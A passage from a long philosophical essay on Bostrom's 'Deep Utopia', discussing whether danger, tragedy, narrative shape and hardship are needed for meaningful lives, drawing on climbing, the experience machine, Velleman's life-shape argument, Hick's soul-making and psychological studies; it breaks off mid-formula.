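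Hammerton's second criticism is that Bostrom doesn't properly defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, though Hammerton grants that it is plausible. On Bostrom's theory, loving and appreciating what is good is enough for a meaningful life. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, so people whom nobody needs would fall short. The birthday party is a better reply than a new theory, because the granddaughter does produce something of value by giving an old man a happy evening he would not have had without her.

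Hammerton also thinks that many readers won't see why the problem matters. Bostrom says at the start that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that extreme cases help isolate what people value, as a particle accelerator isolates the parts of an atom. But he doesn't return to either point or show which of his discussions would help anyone choose.

### When everyone knows who will win

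In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts that sport would survive in a solved world, because the results might be too easy to predict. Nobody now fully understands the biology and training behind a weightlifter's success, so an unknown may turn out to have a great talent. If a computer could read people's genes and training plans and predict exactly how much each of them would lift in two years, only a handful of people with the best genes would bother to compete. The gold medal would then depend on something like one of them missing a training session to go to his mother's funeral.

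Team games would stay unpredictable for longer, because nobody can predict every gust of wind. The computer might give the Boston Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning, which is not much worse than what betting models do now. But if athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one, and athletes would spend their time arguing about what counts as an unfair advantage.

This is a problem for spectators, who want suspense, but less of one for the athletes. The computer can predict that a woman will lift 140 kilograms only because she will train for two years, and she still has to do the training. On Bradford's account, her effort gives the lift its value, and she makes the same effort whether or not the computer predicts the lift.

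People could also easily restore the suspense without anyone getting hurt. They could agree not to look at the forecast, just as climbers agree not to use helicopters. Organisers could match opponents so closely that the forecast gave each a 50% chance of winning, as golf handicaps roughly do, or they could add an element of chance, as card games do. People still play chess, even though computers have been much better at it for decades.

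### What danger adds to a climb

Many climbers would say that a mountain is different from a chessboard because it can kill them. There are three things they might mean, and each would require something different from a good world. Suppose a climber crosses a steep face on a rope:

- There is an **actual loss** if the rope breaks and she dies.
- There is a **possible loss** if the rope could break, whether or not it does.
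- There is a **believed loss** if she thinks the rope could break, when in fact somebody has hung an invisible net below her.

People disagree about whether a good climb must carry a real possibility of loss or whether it is enough for the climber to believe it does. Hardly anyone thinks the loss must actually happen.

The climber's fear, concentration and relief at the top all depend on what she believes, and her courage seems to as well. If someone secretly swaps a gunman's bullets for blanks, and a bodyguard steps in front of the gun expecting to die, almost everyone would call him brave, even after learning of the swap. If they are right, Nussbaum's claim about courage needs correcting, because a person who reasonably believes in a risk can be just as brave as one who really faces it.

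A climb's difficulty doesn't depend on real danger. The holds are just as small with a net below, and using them takes the same strength and skill.

A real danger does let the climber's skill save her life, whereas with the net she would have lived even if she had placed her feet badly. This resembles the good that Hurka thinks games lack, since her skill has a useful result. But her life needed saving only because she had put it at risk, and nobody is better off than if she had stayed in the valley. This kind of usefulness wouldn't help the utopians, who wanted somebody to need their houses.

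Suits makes a related point with a story, retold by Mitchell, about two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul. Both are bored, and Abdul has so little purpose that he idly considers suicide. Sport irritates them because its rules are artificial, so they cheat at everything until they conclude that the only contest left is a fight to the death. They agree to begin at dawn. The Grasshopper points out that this is also a rule, and just as arbitrary as the rules of chess. Even with their lives at risk, the generals were still playing a game. Similarly, a climb that might kill someone has no more purpose than a safe one, only worse consequences if it goes wrong.

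### Why people take up dangerous sports

Research on motives suggests that most people who take up dangerous sports want something other than the danger, so a safe version wouldn't necessarily disappoint them. The sociologist Stephen Lyng spent several years among skydivers and described them in *Edgework* (1990). They prized the skill of staying in control when a situation was close to chaos, and they tended to dislike dangers that they couldn't influence.

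Matthew Barlow, Tim Woodman and Lew Hardy found in *Great Expectations* (2013) that skydivers mostly wanted intense sensations. Mountaineers didn't especially want these. They wanted a sense of agency, or control over their own lives, and help managing their emotions. Skydivers might therefore get what they want from a danger they only believe is real. For mountaineers, a safety system could do harm if it took decisions away from them, as a guide who shouted instructions all day would, but a rescuer who did nothing until someone fell would leave every decision to the climber.

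These studies relied on what people said about sports that were already dangerous, and none had the same people try the sport with the danger removed and everything else unchanged. Climbers also try to reduce the danger they face. They check the weather, test their knots and buy better ropes, and they don't usually complain that a new rope makes climbing less worthwhile. A few climb without ropes, and some of them may value the real possibility of falling, but even they generally practise a route until they hardly ever fall off it.

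### Zones without rescue

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom briefly mentions places where utopia would be suspended. Alexander says these remarks are the only sentences in the book that he liked without reservation, and he works out in Astral Codex Ten what such a place would involve. People who die there would stay dead, and a climber who falls into a crevasse could not call on the tiny robots that would take her safely back to bed elsewhere in utopia.

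Alexander then imagines a man dying in a crevasse who shouts that he regrets his choice and wants to be saved. He suggests that climbers could perhaps agree on a safe word beforehand, but asks whether the law should allow zones with no safe word, where people really do die if they fall. He calls this a tough question and leaves it open.

A safe word would remove most of the danger, because the only people who died would be those killed at once, knocked unconscious, or too proud to use it. Anyone who thinks the danger has to be real may therefore want the zone to have no safe word. Someone who could rescue a person in the zone would then have to listen to them beg and do nothing.

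Defenders of the strict zone could compare the man in the crevasse to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. When he begged to be released, the crew were right to tie him tighter, because they were protecting everything he would want later, and within an hour he was glad they had. The man in the crevasse will die unless someone rescues him, so leaving him there can't serve anything he would want later.

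It is also hard to see what the climber gains from being left there. He wanted to climb in real danger, and he has done that. If the rescuers had truly meant not to come, rescuing him now wouldn't change the fact that his climb was dangerous. Only later climbers would lose something, because they would hear about the rescue and expect to be rescued too. So the rescuers would be letting him die to keep the danger believable for other people.

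Courts don't enforce every contract, and they probably shouldn't enforce one that requires rescuers to let someone die when they could help. The case for holding a person to such a contract is that he enjoyed a danger that was credible only because rescuers had left others to die, and he agreed to the same terms. This argument has some force, and it is roughly why people think they should keep promises that have become inconvenient. But mountain rescue teams already go out even for climbers who ignored every warning, and few people think this wrongs the climbers who were careful.

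The problem would be smaller if no rescuer could reach him in time. A climber today who goes alone to a remote range in Antarctica knows that help is days away, and if she falls, nobody has to refuse to rescue her. A solved world could have similar zones, where the nearest robot is three days away. Someone would still have to decide to keep the robots that far away, and defend that decision to the man's children. But they would make it before he called for help, and a robot would set out as soon as he called.

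### A million deaths a year

A danger that looks small to each person can kill many people. If 10 billion people each took one risk a year with a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, about 1 million would die each year. Rescue that works 99% of the time would save all but about 10,000 of them.

| Arrangement | Deaths a year | Risk that people believe they take | Risk that they take |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
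| Rescue that works 99% of the time | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Secret rescue that always works | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Open rescue that always works | 0 | None | None |

A million deaths is not far below the number that road accidents cause now. If people no longer aged, the risks would also add up over very long lives. At a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year, half of any group would be dead after about 7,000 years. Each death would leave behind parents, friends or children who had perhaps never wanted anyone to climb, and in a world without disease it might be the only kind of bereavement they ever knew.

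Rescue that usually works seems like a good compromise. The climber still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling and needing help, and she could still die, which satisfies anyone who thinks the possibility of death is what matters. Anyone who prefers the first row to the second must believe that a climb is better when the chance of dying is a hundred times higher, and better by enough to justify 990,000 more deaths a year. The arguments about courage and achievement don't come close to supporting that belief.

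The number of such deaths also depends on how many people want the danger. If only 1 person in 100 did, there would be 10,000 a year without rescue and 100 with rescue that worked 99% of the time. Designers who imposed danger on people who hadn't asked for it, because they thought it was good for everyone, would be responsible for any deaths beyond these.

Secret rescue seems to let people believe they are in danger without anyone dying, but it would be very hard to keep secret. A million people a year would notice that they had survived falls that should have killed them, and anyone who counted the deaths would find none. To protect the secret, the designers would have to fake some deaths and hide the survivors. The survivors' families would then grieve for people who were alive, so the deception would cause the loss it was meant to prevent.

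### Whether people would mind that the danger was false

Even if the designers could keep their secret, climbers might object to living under a false belief. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. They would think they were really climbing Everest or writing a great novel. Nozick expected people to refuse the machine, and he took this to show that they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

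Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by telling people that they were already living in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that only 13% wanted to leave when told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison. The share was 54% when he told them nothing about their real life, and 50% when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

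If people cared about reality above everything, far more than half would have chosen to leave for Monaco. Presumably most would also have left if they cared only about pleasure, since being a rich artist in Monaco sounds very pleasant. De Brigard concludes that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion as another explanation. But someone who left the machine would also lose everyone she had ever known, and staying for their sake would be loyalty rather than bias.

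Dan Weijers tried to remove distractions from Nozick's thought experiment by asking about a stranger called Boris. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine, while only 16% of another 79 said they would plug into Nozick's original version. Both cases are meant to test the same value, so the difference suggests that much of the resistance to Nozick's machine comes from things other than a love of reality, such as fear that the machine will break down. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compares the machine with pills that would disrupt a person's life less, which helps to separate a dislike of tanks and wires from a dislike of illusion.

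Another approach compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and the other in a machine. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses a version by the philosopher Eden Lin, who argues that the real life is better for the person who lives it. Many people would agree, but choosing the real life requires no sacrifice, so even someone who cares only slightly about reality would choose it. The comparison can therefore show that reality matters, but not whether it matters enough to justify dying for it.

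Some philosophers reply that surveys of untrained people can't settle what is valuable, an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses. That is a reasonable reply about what makes a life go well, but climbers' own opinions are the right evidence for whether they would accept a false danger. The surveys suggest that people would be divided, with a large minority at least willing to live with an illusion.

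But the people in these surveys knew about the machine when they answered, while climbers who didn't know they would be rescued would never get to choose whether to accept the illusion. Evidence that many people would accept an illusion doesn't justify imposing one on them.

Climbers could give that permission themselves. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines people who live as Napoleon for a century in a simulation, with little or no memory of who they were before. On a smaller scale, a climber could ask for a machine to remove her memory of the net before she sets out and restore it when she comes down. On the face she believes she could die, and she is as frightened and as brave as any climber now. Her family know she is safe. If she falls, the net catches her, and nobody has to decide whether to listen to her.

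A climber who wants more than this wants a real chance that nobody will save her. Perhaps she is entitled to take that chance with her own life, if she has thought about it and understands what her death would do to her family. That would justify allowing some dangerous mountains, but not keeping danger in the lives of people who never wanted to climb.

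## Whether a good life has to make a good story

A climb that could kill the climber usually makes a better story than a climb over a hidden net, which may be part of why people think it is the better climb. *Serious Stories* applies the same thought to whole worlds in a three-step argument. The first premise is that a world without trouble or pain has no stories worth reading, and the second is that nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.

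### Plots without pain

Yudkowsky lists some of the stories he thinks are the greatest, including the *Iliad*, *The Godfather* and the second season of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, and asks whether any of them isn't tragic. He complains of "Elder Author Syndrome", in which novelists grow old or successful and stop doing horrible things to their characters. In their books, the hero beats the villain with a snap of the fingers, or the villain apologises before the final battle and they become friends again. He compares reading such a book to hearing a fingernail scrape on a blackboard.

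But these books leave out both injury and effort. When a villain apologises, the hero doesn't get hurt and doesn't have to work to win. To find out which one readers miss, someone would have to test stories that leave out only one of them.

Some existing fiction comes close to doing that. In P. G. Wodehouse's *The Code of the Woosters* (1938), Bertie Wooster has to steal a silver cream jug from a country house while avoiding both a beating and a marriage. Things go wrong on nearly every page, but nobody is seriously hurt. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), astronauts have a few weeks to explore a huge alien spacecraft before it leaves the solar system. They face some danger, but readers keep reading mostly to find out what is inside. Stories with pain but no striving do worse. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that nobody would enjoy a story in which someone is tortured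 continuously and nothing changes. Another replied that a type of manga does exactly this, though it has never had as many readers as Wodehouse.

The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, in her own writing manual, *Steering the Craft* (1998), criticised other manuals for treating story and conflict as the same thing, because conflict is only one of the things people do. She listed others, including relating, finding, losing, bearing, discovering, parting and changing, and thought that all stories have change in common. This is a good answer to Bickham's rule that every scene must end in disaster, but a weaker one to Card's claim that stories are about pain, since losing, bearing and parting generally hurt.

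The same caution applies to *kishotenketsu*, a four-part form that began in Chinese poetry and spread to Japan and Korea. Its parts are an introduction, a development, a turn that brings in something apparently unrelated, and a conclusion that connects the two. Japanese teachers illustrate it with a short verse. The first line introduces a thread merchant's two daughters, and the second gives their ages. The third turns to generals, who kill their enemies with bows and arrows, and the last returns to the daughters, who kill with their eyes. Nobody in the verse wants anything or opposes anyone, yet it has a surprise and an ending. English-language writers often describe the form as plot without conflict. It allows for that, but longer works usually include some trouble. Hayao Miyazaki's film *My Neighbour Totoro* (1988), a common example, has no villain, but the mother of its two young heroines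 is in hospital, and the younger girl gets lost trying to reach her.

Writers who invent happy societies often send their characters somewhere worse. Iain M. Banks's Culture gives its citizens everything they want, and in *The Player of Games* (1988) a bored master of board games leaves it to compete in a cruel empire. A commenter on *Serious Stories* recommends Card's *The Worthing Saga*, in which a few people with special powers protect everyone else from pain, then stop because they decide that such a world has no stories. The plot follows Yudkowsky's argument, but Card is one of the writers he got that argument from, so the book doesn't add much evidence.

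Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) is set on a moon where people have enough to eat and live at peace. A monk travels around serving tea and listening to people's troubles. The monk is good at the job but dissatisfied, and walks into the wilderness and meets a robot that wants to know what people need. The novella won a Hugo, one of the main prizes in science fiction. The monk's dissatisfaction is unpleasant, so the book doesn't show that a story can do without bad feelings. But a monk on Pearce's scale, who felt fine and suspected that something better was possible, would have the same reason to set out.

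So the first premise is false as a claim about every story. Stories need something to change or come to light, and most need a character who might not get what they want. The narrower claim that a world without grief would produce no tragedies of its own is more plausible, and many people think tragedies are the best stories.

### Why people admire tragedies

If people admire tragedies because they recognise that suffering gives life depth, a world without suffering might be shallow. Yudkowsky's post and its comments contain three other explanations for why people admire tragedies.

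Yudkowsky suggests that stories have to exaggerate. A reader has only printed letters, so an event must be about ten times as intense as it would be in life to make an impression, and a faithful copy of real feelings would be too faint to notice. Perhaps happiness can't be exaggerated enough for a story. If so, this is a limitation of print. A woman eating breakfast in the sun with her family can feel happy without any exaggeration because she is experiencing it directly.

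Yudkowsky also suggests that pain is easier to produce than pleasure. A novice can cause intense pain with one kick, while an equally intense pleasure might take an expert hours to produce, if anyone could do it at all. Writers who want intensity will therefore tend to use pain. This explanation does apply to real life, because it is about human bodies, but it gives no reason to keep pain. Yudkowsky says that perhaps we should fix the imbalance. He also notes that a victim of torture will do anything to make it stop, and wonders whether people would do anything to continue an equally strong pleasure, which is a reason to be careful about how strong to make pleasure.

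A commenter proposed that painful stories are valuable because the pain in them is bearable to the reader. In his essay "Of Tragedy" (1757), David Hume noted that audiences enjoy a play more the more it makes them weep, although the same events in real life would distress them. He thought the beauty of the writing turned the sorrow into pleasure. On either account, people enjoy *King Lear* partly because they can learn what it is like for a father to lose everything without suffering that loss themselves. This explanation predicts that people will want to read about things they would hate to live through, but the three-step argument requires the opposite.

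Le Guin offered a less flattering explanation in "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973). Her narrator describes a joyful city at a summer festival and complains that educated people tend to think happiness stupid and only evil interesting. The narrator suspects that readers still don't believe in the city, and so adds a child who lives in filth in a locked cellar. Everyone else's happiness somehow depends on that child's misery. Many readers do find Omelas more convincing with the child in it, but they could not sensibly conclude that the child's suffering makes the city better.

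Wanting characters to strive may be different, because boredom is as unpleasant in life as in a story. Yudkowsky asks whether the fingernail feeling would follow people into a life without "a single drop of rain". It might, if they had nothing left to attempt. But he points out that most people haven't been shot at by assassins recently, and their lives don't seem emptier for it.

### Lives with equal totals

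Someone could defend the second premise more carefully by saying that a life goes better when it has the shape of a good story. The philosopher J. David Velleman gives the best-known argument for a similar view in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He asks readers to imagine two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in disaster and misery. Each good or bad moment in one life has an equal in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still say that the first life is better. Dorsey (2015) gives a similar example of a man who suffers disease and disability in childhood and whose talent later takes him to the top of an advertising firm. Dorsey says that people would certainly prefer this life to its mirror image.

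Velleman doesn't think good things count for more simply because they come late. Suppose a politician could have ten years of success either in his thirties or in his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects he wouldn't care which, unless he learned that the later success would end a long climb and the earlier one would come just before a fall. The source of the success matters too. If a politician works for years and then wins an election, the victory shows that his struggles were worth it. If he wins the lottery instead and retires, he may be just as well off from day to day, but his struggles will have been unnecessary.

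The lives of three cellists show how the views differ. Each woman lives eighty years, and the scores measure how well each decade goes for her.

| | Score for each decade | Total | Source of the good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 36 | Failed auditions teach her how to win a place |
| Bea | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 36 | She gives up the cello and wins the lottery |
| Clara | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 36 | Early fame, which she then loses |

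If only the total matters, the three lives are equally good. If the direction also matters, Anna and Bea tie and Clara comes last. Velleman would also put Anna ahead of Bea, because Anna's bad years led to her good ones.

Velleman supports this by considering what follows if well-being adds up over time. Clara's happy childhood would then guarantee her a certain score whatever happened later, and Anna's bad one would limit how good her life could be. He says that nobody finishes the early chapters of a biography thinking that the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". This argument is less convincing than his examples. If a girl has a happy childhood and then dies in an accident at fifteen, her parents may well take comfort in that thought.

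Defenders of the total have several replies. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* gives one for hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter. A middle-aged reader tends to picture each life from about her own age onwards, and from forty onwards Anna's life contains much more happiness than Clara's (26 points against 10 in the table). The reader then thinks she has compared whole lives when she has compared only their second halves. Velleman considers a related suspicion, that people secretly assume adults' joys and miseries are more intense than children's. He answers that people asked for their reasons wouldn't mention this and would just say that it is better for a life to improve. But people often don't know where their preferences come from, so the reasons they give don't rule out such a mistake.

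Another chapter titled *Well-Being and Time* counts narrative only when it affects experience. On this view, Anna is better off than Bea if she feels proud when she looks back, and not otherwise. In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman defend the broader position that a life is only as good as its moments, whatever their order. They argue that such a theory can capture everything important that its critics say it misses.

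The dispute remains open, but it matters less to the three-step argument than it seems to. Velleman calls the uphill story "the story of a better life" and says the life is not better because it would be more enjoyable to tell or hear about, so Clara's fall might still make the best novel of the three.

### Setbacks that lead to something

Velleman's argument still appears to give suffering a role, since Anna's bad years are part of what makes her life a good one. People commonly believe that we should learn from our misfortunes. If lessons only added to the amount of good in a life, someone who was told this just after a tragedy could reply, "No, I think I'll read a book instead," because an equally valuable lesson from an encyclopedia would make up for just as much. Velleman thinks learning from the tragedy does more, because it makes the tragedy part of the person's progress and so keeps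 it from being a total loss.

Velleman also compares two lives. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, followed at once by a happy second marriage. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness with the same partner. The two lives are equally happy from day to day, but he would rather have the second life because the efforts made in it succeeded.

In "The Narrative Calculus" (2015), Antti Kauppinen argues that the order of good and bad years has no value in itself for the person living them. Lives that improve seem better because they usually also make good stories in another sense. On his account, the value an event has in someone's life story depends on how much it contributes to her goals, how valuable those goals are, and how far her actions make her success deserved. Anna's failed auditions add value to her story because she learned from them, while Bea's add none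 because the lottery had no connection with them. A toothache would add no value to either story. If a good teacher could have shown Anna the same things without the failures, the lessons would have contributed just as much.

Douglas Portmore's account seems to leave more room for suffering. In "Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice" (2007), he argues that it is good for people when their sacrifices turn out not to have been for nothing, and that the benefit depends on how much they gave up rather than how hard they worked. If two climbers train equally hard but only one gives up a job she loved to go, reaching the summit benefits her more than it benefits the other climber.

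But even this gives nobody a reason to look for sacrifices. Suppose the job was worth 10 points to her. If reaching the summit makes up for at most those 10, she ends up no better off than if she had climbed the mountain and kept the job. If reaching it gave her back 12, she could improve her life by always choosing the way that required the greatest sacrifice, which is absurd. Velleman similarly says that if means added value of their own, people ought to pursue their goals as indirectly as possible. Sacrifices also don't have to hurt much. The immortal father who turns down a year's work abroad to be with his five-year-old gives up something he would have loved, but he may enjoy the whole year at home.

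Velleman compares lives with equal totals, but abolitionists want to raise the total by ending suffering. A fourth woman whose life rated 8 in every decade would have 64 points. To prefer Anna's life, which totals 36, someone would have to value its shape at more than 28 points. An improving life also doesn't have to start badly. On Pearce's scale, Anna could rise from 72 to 98 over her eighty years, with each decade building on the last.

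The accounts of redemption are more useful to people who have already suffered. A man who spent his twenties in prison can't get those years back, but if Velleman is right, he can still change what they contribute to his life. That is a good reason to help him make something of them, but it doesn't justify sending anyone else to prison.

### People who don't see their lives as stories

In "Against Narrativity" (2004), Galen Strawson rejects two claims that people often confuse. The first is that human beings naturally experience their lives as stories, and the second is that they ought to. Some people feel that their present self was there in childhood and will be there in old age. Others, whom he calls episodic, remember their past but don't feel that their present self was there. Strawson says he is episodic and doesn't think his life is worse for it. He adds that people who keep retelling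 their past tend to change it, so the habit can make it harder for them to understand themselves.

Strawson's evidence is mostly his own experience and his reading of writers such as Montaigne, so it is hard to know how many people are like him. But a few would be enough to refute the claim that every good life must feel like a story. His view doesn't refute Velleman, whose claim is about how events are related, not whether anyone narrates them. An episodic Anna would still owe her place in the orchestra to her failures, but it is harder to say what good that does her if she feels no particular connection with the woman who failed.

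### How people rate the end of a life

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, tested how much the ending of a life affects people's judgements of it. Some participants read about Jen, a fictional woman who was extremely happy until she died instantly in a car accident at 30 or 60. Others read a version in which she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the rest. All participants then rated how desirable her life was and how much happiness it contained. Daniel Kahneman describes part of this work in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

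Doubling the length of Jen's happy life made almost no difference to the ratings, and adding the five pleasant years lowered them. Diener and his colleagues call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. They also found that people rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some extra years that were still bad, but less so. They call this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

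If each of Jen's first thirty years is worth 9 points and each of the extra five is worth 6, the longer life totals 300 points and the shorter one 270, so anyone adding up the years should prefer the longer life. Raters might instead have been judging the average year, which falls from 9 to about 8.6. But the average would fall equally wherever the milder years came, and in the third part of the research those years had a weaker effect in the middle of the life than at the end, so endings do seem to count for more.

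This is good evidence of how people judge a life they read about, but not of how to live. Jen's friends wouldn't wish she had died at 30 and missed five pleasant years. Someone who acted on the Solzhenitsyn effect would think they were doing an old prisoner a favour by adding a few moderately bad years to his life. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (2009), by Paul Rozin and Jennifer Stellar, extended the research to events after a person's death and found that these changed how happy people judged the life to have been. Nothing that happens after a woman dies can change how happy she was, so at least some of these judgements are mistakes, which makes the ratings look even less like a guide to living. Readers seem to let the ending affect their judgement of the whole life, as they might with a novel.

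### Retelling a life as a hero's journey

In more recent experiments, reported in *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (2023), Rogers, Chicas and colleagues asked people about their own lives. The "hero's journey" is Joseph Campbell's name for a plot he found in myths from many cultures, in which someone leaves home, overcomes trials and comes back changed. Rogers and colleagues reduced it to seven elements: a protagonist, a change of circumstances, a quest, allies, a challenge, a transformation and a legacy.

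In a survey of 592 Americans, people who saw their lives as more like a hero's journey also found them much more meaningful (a standardised coefficient of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is partly to be expected, because the hero's journey questionnaire included statements such as "My life has a clear objective", which is close to saying that one's life has meaning. When the researchers controlled for nine related traits, the coefficient fell to 0.42.

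They then tested whether retelling a life could make it feel more meaningful. On the first day, 381 people rated how meaningful their lives were. On the second, half answered prompts about the seven elements in their own past and described how they might be "a hero on an epic journey". The rest wrote about neutral things, such as two noticeable items in their homes. Afterwards, those who had retold their lives rated the meaning in them at 5.14 on average, compared with 4.83 for the others. The effect is small (0.22 standard deviations), and the comparison task was rather dull.

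A further experiment with 449 people tried to find out whether the story itself mattered:

| Writing task | Average rating of meaning |
|---|---|
| Full hero's journey | 5.73 |
| Separate episodes of being a hero | 5.49 |
| The same elements in random order, without the heroic theme | 5.46 |
| Neutral description | 5.20 |

The full version beat the neutral one again, but its lead over each partial version was small enough to be chance. Rogers and colleagues infer that the elements and the heroic theme both help, since each raised ratings when they analysed all four groups together. Their inference is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that people need the whole plot in the right order.

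In another of their experiments, people looked for a hidden pattern in strings of letters. Those who had written a hero's journey judged that about 12.3 of 30 strings fit the pattern, compared with 11.1 for the others, but they were no more accurate. The exercise may therefore make people more likely to see meaning whether or not it is there.

The team got the main result several times with new participants, which is encouraging, but all of them were American and most of the ratings came right after the writing. A related finding shows why other researchers' attempts to repeat the result would be useful. An earlier experiment suggested that life feels more meaningful to people who have just encountered a coherent pattern, but FORRT's *Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life* lists two failed attempts to repeat it, both by Ratner and colleagues. The two attempts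 have the same title and may be one study.

Even if the hero's journey result holds up, it doesn't support keeping hardship. The exercise made people's pasts feel more meaningful by getting them to describe the same events differently. For the prompt about challenges, participants had to give an obstacle "such as a nemesis/rival or negative event", so a difficult exam or a strong chess opponent would qualify. Psychologists have directly studied the separate question of whether people who have been through worse things find more meaning in their lives.

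### Judging a utopia by its stories

Scott Alexander proposes in Astral Codex Ten that a fair test of Bostrom's solved world is whether anyone can set a story in it. He complains that *Deep Utopia* includes stories about a fox who wants to improve the world and a space heater that inherits a fortune, but none about people living in the utopia. He isn't sure he could write one himself. He can imagine sports, communities and rituals, but has trouble seeing how they would fit together in a world without limits.

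Alexander's test is better than the second premise, because he asks for a story in which outsiders would recognise the characters' lives as happy and meaningful, not for an exciting one. To write it, a utopian would have to fill in details that a summary can hide. Alexander's example is religious ritual, one of the things Bostrom hopes will still give people a purpose. He imagines people so intelligent that they can work out which religion is true and exactly what each act of worship achieves, and suspects that going to church would then feel like doing their taxes. That is a real problem, and he found it by picturing a particular person in church.

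But a failure to write the story could have other causes. A twelfth-century monk couldn't have written a convincing comedy about an office, but that doesn't make offices uninhabitable. When Alexander gets stuck, it may be because the utopia is flawed or because it is so far from anything he knows. Several good writers getting stuck at the same point would be better evidence of a flaw in the utopia than one writer getting stuck.

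An ordinary reader would judge the test by whether the story is gripping, and passing it that way proves even less. Solzhenitsyn's *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* (1962) is a superb story, but it takes place in a labour camp where nobody would choose to live. It ends with its hero falling asleep content because he got extra food and didn't fall ill.

A utopian who wanted to use the test well could describe an ordinary Tuesday in the life of someone living in the utopia, including whom she sees, what she is trying to do and what she would mind losing. Readers could then say whether they would swap their own Tuesday for hers. Some would probably want her day despite finding it a little dull to read about.

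## Whether hardship makes people stronger or their lives more meaningful

A hard life can make a gripping story without benefiting the person who lives it. Many people believe, however, that being poor, ill or bereaved makes someone tougher, kinder or wiser than an easy life would. Unlike Nussbaum's claim about courage, this is a claim about hardship's effects, so it justifies keeping hardship only if nothing less unpleasant would have them.

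### Hick and Brady on character

The English philosopher John Hick gave this belief its best-known religious form in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He thought people start out unfinished and have to grow into good ones, a process he called soul-making. Sceptics, he thought, pictured a God who had made finished human beings and then owed them a comfortable home. In Hick's *Extract 1*, a passage reprinted on a website for students, he argues that a "permanent hedonistic paradise" of this kind could not serve God's purpose. According to *John Hick's Theodicy*, a set of lecture notes from the College of Charleston, nobody in this paradise could come to harm and no action could turn out badly, so people would have no science and no use for courage or fortitude.

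In *Why Should Soul-Making Be Necessary?*, Bayne (2018) asks why God didn't create people who were virtuous from the start. Hick answers that virtues people gain through their own right decisions are "intrinsically more valuable" than ready-made ones (quoted in Piippo 2012). *God and the problem of evil* notes that Hick himself calls this a value judgement. Surveys can't refute that judgement, but they can test the other part of his view, that hardship improves people.

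Brady reaches a similar conclusion without relying on God. He claims that remorse is itself a fitting response, and he also thinks suffering helps people develop virtues they lack. In *Precis of Suffering and Virtue*, Brady (2021) lists fortitude, perseverance, courage, creativity and humility (the last two of which he connects with vulnerability), compassion and wisdom. He concludes that "for creatures like us" virtue would be impossible without some suffering. He also says that much suffering has no value and that people should relieve it, and he admits that he says too little in his book about when suffering helps.

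The words "creatures like us" limit the conclusion considerably. A child may need to be left out of a game before she understands how it feels, but that is a fact about how children now learn. Pearce proposes to change human biology, and so to change facts like this one.

### People whom suffering crushes

Suffering often doesn't improve people, and it is least likely to when it is most severe. A baby who dies of malaria at six months doesn't become braver or wiser. Some adults die in prison camps, and some survivors come out unable to trust anyone.

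Hick accepts that nobody can show that every pain serves a good purpose. One of his two main replies is that soul-making continues after death, so the baby still has time to grow. But if she can become a good person in the next life without malaria, her illness wasn't necessary for soul-making.

His other reply is that suffering has to look haphazard. Suppose every patient in a hospital had exactly the illness that would do them most good, and everyone knew it. Visitors would have no reason to pity the patients and doctors would have no reason to treat them, so nobody would learn compassion. This ingenious argument may explain why a soul-making world would contain some pointless suffering. It doesn't explain why there is so much, since people could presumably learn compassion from far fewer children's deaths. It also means that the baby's death benefits other people, not the baby.

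Hemmingsen (2019), in *Soul-making and social progress*, argues that Hick's view commits him to opposing social progress. If the present amount and distribution of suffering is right for soul-making, reducing it is a mistake. A follower of Hick could answer that the struggle against malaria builds character too. But once the struggle succeeds, the next generation will have neither the disease nor the struggle, and Hick's follower has to say whether that generation is worse off.

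### A survey of 2,398 Americans

The best-known evidence that a little hardship helps comes from *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* by Seery, Holman and Silver (2010). They asked 2,398 American adults which of 37 bad events they had experienced, such as assault, divorce, a parent's death, serious money trouble and floods, and counted up to four occurrences of each. Respondents reported an average of 7.7 events, and 194 people (8.1%) reported none.

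Up to three times over the next two years, respondents answered questions about distress, life satisfaction, and how much their health interfered with work and friendships. They also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress related to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In general, people who had been through more were worse off on all four measures. But a curve described the results better than a straight line, and people with two to four bad events tended to do better than people with none. The published coefficients allow a rough calculation of how much better. For life satisfaction the curve is

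0.340*x* − 0.100*x*²

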